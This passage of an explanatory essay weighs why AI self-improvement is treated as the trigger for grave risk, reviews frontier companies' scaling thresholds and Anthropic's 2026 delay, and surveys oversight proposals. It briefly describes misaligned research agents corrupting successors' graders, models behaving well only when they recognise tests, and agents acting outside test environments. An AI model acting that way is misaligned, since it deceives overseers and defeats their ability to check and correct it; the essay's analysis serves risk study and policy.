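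- Time horizons could keep doubling every three months through 2027, or slow towards the old rate of seven. The change would matter more if it also appeared on messy tasks that a computer cannot score.
- A company could stop hiring researchers and let AI allocate most of its experimental compute while its models kept improving. If it instead kept finding new research jobs that only people could do, a later date would be more plausible.
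- For an intelligence explosion in particular, the key observation is whether software progress keeps accelerating when a company's compute and human workforce grow slowly. If progress slows instead, the date for an explosion should move later even if AI is replacing researchers on schedule.

A deliberate pause would also delay automation, but it wouldn't be evidence that the remaining technical problems were harder than expected.

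## Why self-improvement is treated as the trigger for risk

Calls for a pause usually rest on the last step of the claim, which is that the gravest risk from AI begins when AI starts to improve itself. People defend this step with arguments about speed, oversight, power and the loss of early warnings. Only some of these arguments depend on an intelligence explosion.

### Capabilities could outrun protection

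The argument from speed has three premises:

1. Protection against dangerous AI takes time, because researchers have to work out how to make systems safe, legislatures have to pass laws, and hospitals and utilities have to build defences.
2. Self-improvement would speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up this protective work.
3. The danger depends on how far capabilities are ahead of protection.

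If all three are true, self-improvement adds risk even when each new system is no worse than the one people would have built a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, uses this reasoning to call for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

The dispute is over the second premise. Chan and colleagues think it is true in biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could keep pace with each other.

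The slow parts of protective work limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose AI progress becomes ten times as fast, but half of the protective work consists of trials, manufacturing and legislation that AI can't speed up. However fast the other half gets, protection as a whole can at most double its pace. In one year, capabilities would advance as much as they previously did in ten, while protection would advance by no more than two years' worth.

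Critics of the argument reply that AI can also do safety research, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including privacy violations. Taking one behaviour at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models on its own. In all ten cases, it improved the models' scores on public benchmarks without making them less capable.

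That is a good result, but the benchmarks cover failures that researchers already know about. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and Anthropic itself calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". Agents do best at research with a clear score, which is more common in capabilities research than in safety research. AI help will therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it.

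Physical delays also slow some of the dangers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology very much, because experiments and supply chains for special materials take time. Anyone trying to build a new weapon would face the same delays. The argument from speed is strongest for threats that need little more than software, or that spread by themselves once released.

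### People could lose the ability to check

The argument from oversight doesn't require progress to accelerate at all. It runs as follows:

1. As AI takes over research, people see less of the work and get less practice at it, so they become worse at finding mistakes.
2. People can't yet rely on AI systems to do the checking for them.
3. Some AI system may be misaligned.
4. A misaligned system that does AI research can shape its successors.

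Anthropic accepts something close to the first premise. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. On the second premise, Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and report that recent models have become harder to oversee.

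The fourth premise explains why self-improvement poses a special risk. A misaligned chatbot can do harm only through its own actions, and the harm ends when the company replaces it, but a misaligned research agent might write the practice tasks and graders for the next model, which would write them for the one after that. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system in this way. Even without bad intent, a grader that accidentally rewards convincing reports over true ones would pass its fault on to later models.

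Small risks add up over many generations. If each new generation has a 5 percent chance of picking up a serious fault that nobody notices, and such faults persist, the chance that the tenth generation has one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

A company could guard against this by requiring a person's approval before each large training run and before a new model starts doing research. People would then keep their authority even if they did none of the research.

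The person signing needs reliable information, which is hard to get. Kirgis and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours to read the logs of two short agent projects. If a faster loop produces ten times as many logs, reviewers must either read a smaller share or delay the loop. Even a reviewer who can't follow the research can refuse to approve it until the model has passed tests that outsiders designed. Approval points can therefore work if the developer is willing to wait, but a developer that fears its rivals won't wait may turn them into a formality.

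### A small lead could become decisive

Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of the argument from power in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The leading AI project is usually only months ahead of the next one, which matters little while progress is slow. But if AI went from human level to superintelligence within days, the leader could finish that transition before its closest rival had begun it, and could then stop anyone else from catching up.

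A lead of fixed length gives a larger advantage as progress speeds up. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, software efficiency at first doubles in 4.5 months, so a leader three months ahead of a rival can run about 1.6 times as many automated researchers per chip. By the end of the ninth doubling, the same three-month lead lets it run about 14 times as many. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

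The usual objection is that rivals follow too closely for any developer to pull far ahead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chan and colleagues also note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that gains in fields that favour defence could make the world more stable.

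This is a strong objection to Bostrom's version. A frontier training run takes months, and turning better software into military power would take longer still, so a takeover within days is unlikely on present evidence. The objection is weaker against the worries Chan and colleagues describe. They think a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. That fear could start a war even if the lead would never have become decisive.

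Competition between companies or countries also does little to restrain people inside the leading one, even if a rival lab is only three months behind. Someone with secret access to a company's best system could use it to persuade or pressure officials in their own country. In the longer run, a government that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

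### There might be no second chance

People have usually learned to control a technology from accidents they could survive. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied crashes. AI could become safer in the same way if moderately capable systems caused moderate harm and people corrected the problem before anyone built a more dangerous system. Ord argues that self-improvement would remove this opportunity by making the jump from one released model to the next much larger.

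The size of the jump from one model to the next is the speed of progress multiplied by the time between releases. If progress were ten times as fast and a company still released a model every three months, each model would improve on the last by as much as models now improve in two and a half years. To keep the jumps as small as they are now, the company would have to release a model about every nine days.

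But Ord's statement that society would lose "any opportunity" to learn from the systems in between is too strong. Those systems would still exist, at least inside the company, because the loop has to pass through them, and their behavior could still reveal risks. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their test environments in several incidents, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites one of them as a sign of growing risk.

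The argument still has some force, because a warning helps only if the right people hear it and have time to act. Companies may keep their best research models to themselves, and a company in a close race has reasons to treat a warning as a minor bug. Tests can also miss the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give no warning until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Of the four arguments, this one depends most on company policy, since outside evaluation of internal models would provide many of the missing warnings.

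### Catastrophe without self-improvement, and self-improvement without catastrophe

Self-improvement is not necessary for a catastrophe. A terrorist group could use a model to make a biological weapon whether people or machines had designed the model. People could also lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions in companies, armies and governments to AI until they could no longer take them back. Anthropic's risk report analyses misaligned models in high-stakes settings separately from the risks of automated research. An intelligence explosion would mainly bring these dangers forward, leaving less time to prepare.

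Self-improvement is not enough to cause a catastrophe either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, distinguishes full automation from what happens afterwards. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled made Davidson much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A speed-up that large rules out the view that scarce compute prevents any big gain from extra labour, but compute could still run short later.

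A loop could therefore fade, or people could keep it under supervision. The two possibilities weaken different arguments.

| Argument | If the loop fades | If people effectively supervise every round |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Much weaker, unless progress is very fast before it fades | Still applies if the supervisors choose to go fast |
| Oversight | Still applies; people can lose track of slow research too | Mostly fails |
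| Power | Weaker, because rivals have time to catch up | Still applies; the supervisors may be the people who seize power |
| No second chance | Weaker, because later jumps are smaller | Weaker, because people can stop and test |

Fading does little to make a self-improvement loop easier to oversee, and human supervision does little to limit how powerful the system becomes. A loop that faded early and stayed under supervision would probably be about as risky as AI development is today. That isn't safe, but in that case there would be no reason to treat self-improvement as the start of the gravest danger.

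### How the idea became a rule

In response to these worries, frontier companies have set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger precautions. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. According to Zinner, a model meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's whole research staff without costing much more than they do, or the threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings what previously took two.

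The doubling must meet several conditions. Anthropic has to compare the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

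OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) both distinguish between speeding up research and fully automating it.

| Company | Accelerated research | Full automation | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | A model could replace all its researchers at competitive cost | Closer recording and monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment assessments, risk reports with outside review |
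| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft of the weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

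The same facts could lead to a different conclusion under each of these thresholds. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the answer would depend on what counts as "substantially". The baselines also differ. Progress has sped up since 2024 for reasons other than automation, so a given pace is a larger speed-up when compared with 2024 than with the fastest later period without much help from AI.

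The consequences differ even more. Only OpenAI's policy requires development to stop, and that requirement may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the policy after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described the stronger safeguards the model would need for release. This suggests that a Critical rating for self-improvement might also lead to new safeguards and a fairly short delay rather than a long halt.

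OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity but only for the High level in self-improvement. OpenAI was apparently still asking whether its models' capacity for self-improvement had reached High, the lower of the two levels.

### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about this risk twice. In May it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but it also relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked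 that research could accelerate greatly well before full automation. The doubling test in the current policy addresses that possibility.

METR's second review, in November, covered Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which a company can cross while its models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

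Between 26 October and 10 November, Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its sale of shares. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by the progress it expected future models to bring.

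The last statement is explicitly not based on what Anthropic had observed from its current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the assessment covers a single model, while the later statement is about the company's overall pace.

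A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a model was in development, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

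Cotra went further than Anthropic and concluded from METR's estimate that the company had already crossed the threshold in practice. That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace over an earlier period, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress. If progress was unusually fast during part of that earlier period, the recent pace could be double the average but less than double the fastest pace.

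Meeting the threshold has had limited formal consequences so far. Anthropic's plans under the policy include recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

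### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced steps beyond those plans in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

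Anthropic's step aimed most directly at self-improvement is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. With a 14-day wait, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year, and with a 90-day wait at most four. If a new model takes three months to train, a 14-day wait lengthens each round by only about 15 percent, while a 90-day wait doubles it. The 14-day wait would have little effect on today's development but would slow it considerably if rounds shrank to a few weeks. Even so, the previous model can continue the research during the wait, and agents can keep improving scaffolds.

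In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that full self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by 12 weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced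 AI first.

Their disagreement depends heavily on how long it would take to learn to align a superintelligent system. If a year or two of careful work were enough, delays of weeks or months at the leading companies could provide a useful part of that time. If it takes much longer, as Lifland expects, such delays will make little difference unless other developers slow down too.

### Proposals for public oversight

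Voluntary delays depend on the company that makes them, so several proposals would give governments a role. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier.

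Chan and colleagues made a broader set of proposals in September. They would have governments consider:

- requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how people oversee the work;
- having independent bodies evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or placing inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants;
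- limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or making further development conditional on adequate safeguards;
- preparing ways to pause particular automated research jobs in data centres;
- developing methods to verify compliance with a future international agreement.

They want governments to prepare all this in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

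One objection to these measures is the power they would create. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, which would worsen the concentration of power the rule was supposed to prevent. Another objection is the harm caused by delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and if AI does speed up medicine, slowing its development will mean more deaths like his. National rules might also allow developers in countries without them to take the lead.

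These objections apply least to reporting requirements, which slow nobody down and would supply data that forecasters now lack. Their main drawback is the risk of leaks, because figures that reveal how fast a company is progressing may also help its competitors. Confidential reports to a regulator or auditor would reduce that risk, but the public would have to rely on someone else's summary, as it already does with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

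A limit on capability growth would do more to slow an intelligence explosion, but it is much harder to write. Legislators would have to choose a measure of capability, and companies could stay within the limit while their models improved quickly at something the measure misses. Anthropic's general index already understated how much better one unreleased model was at the company's own research.
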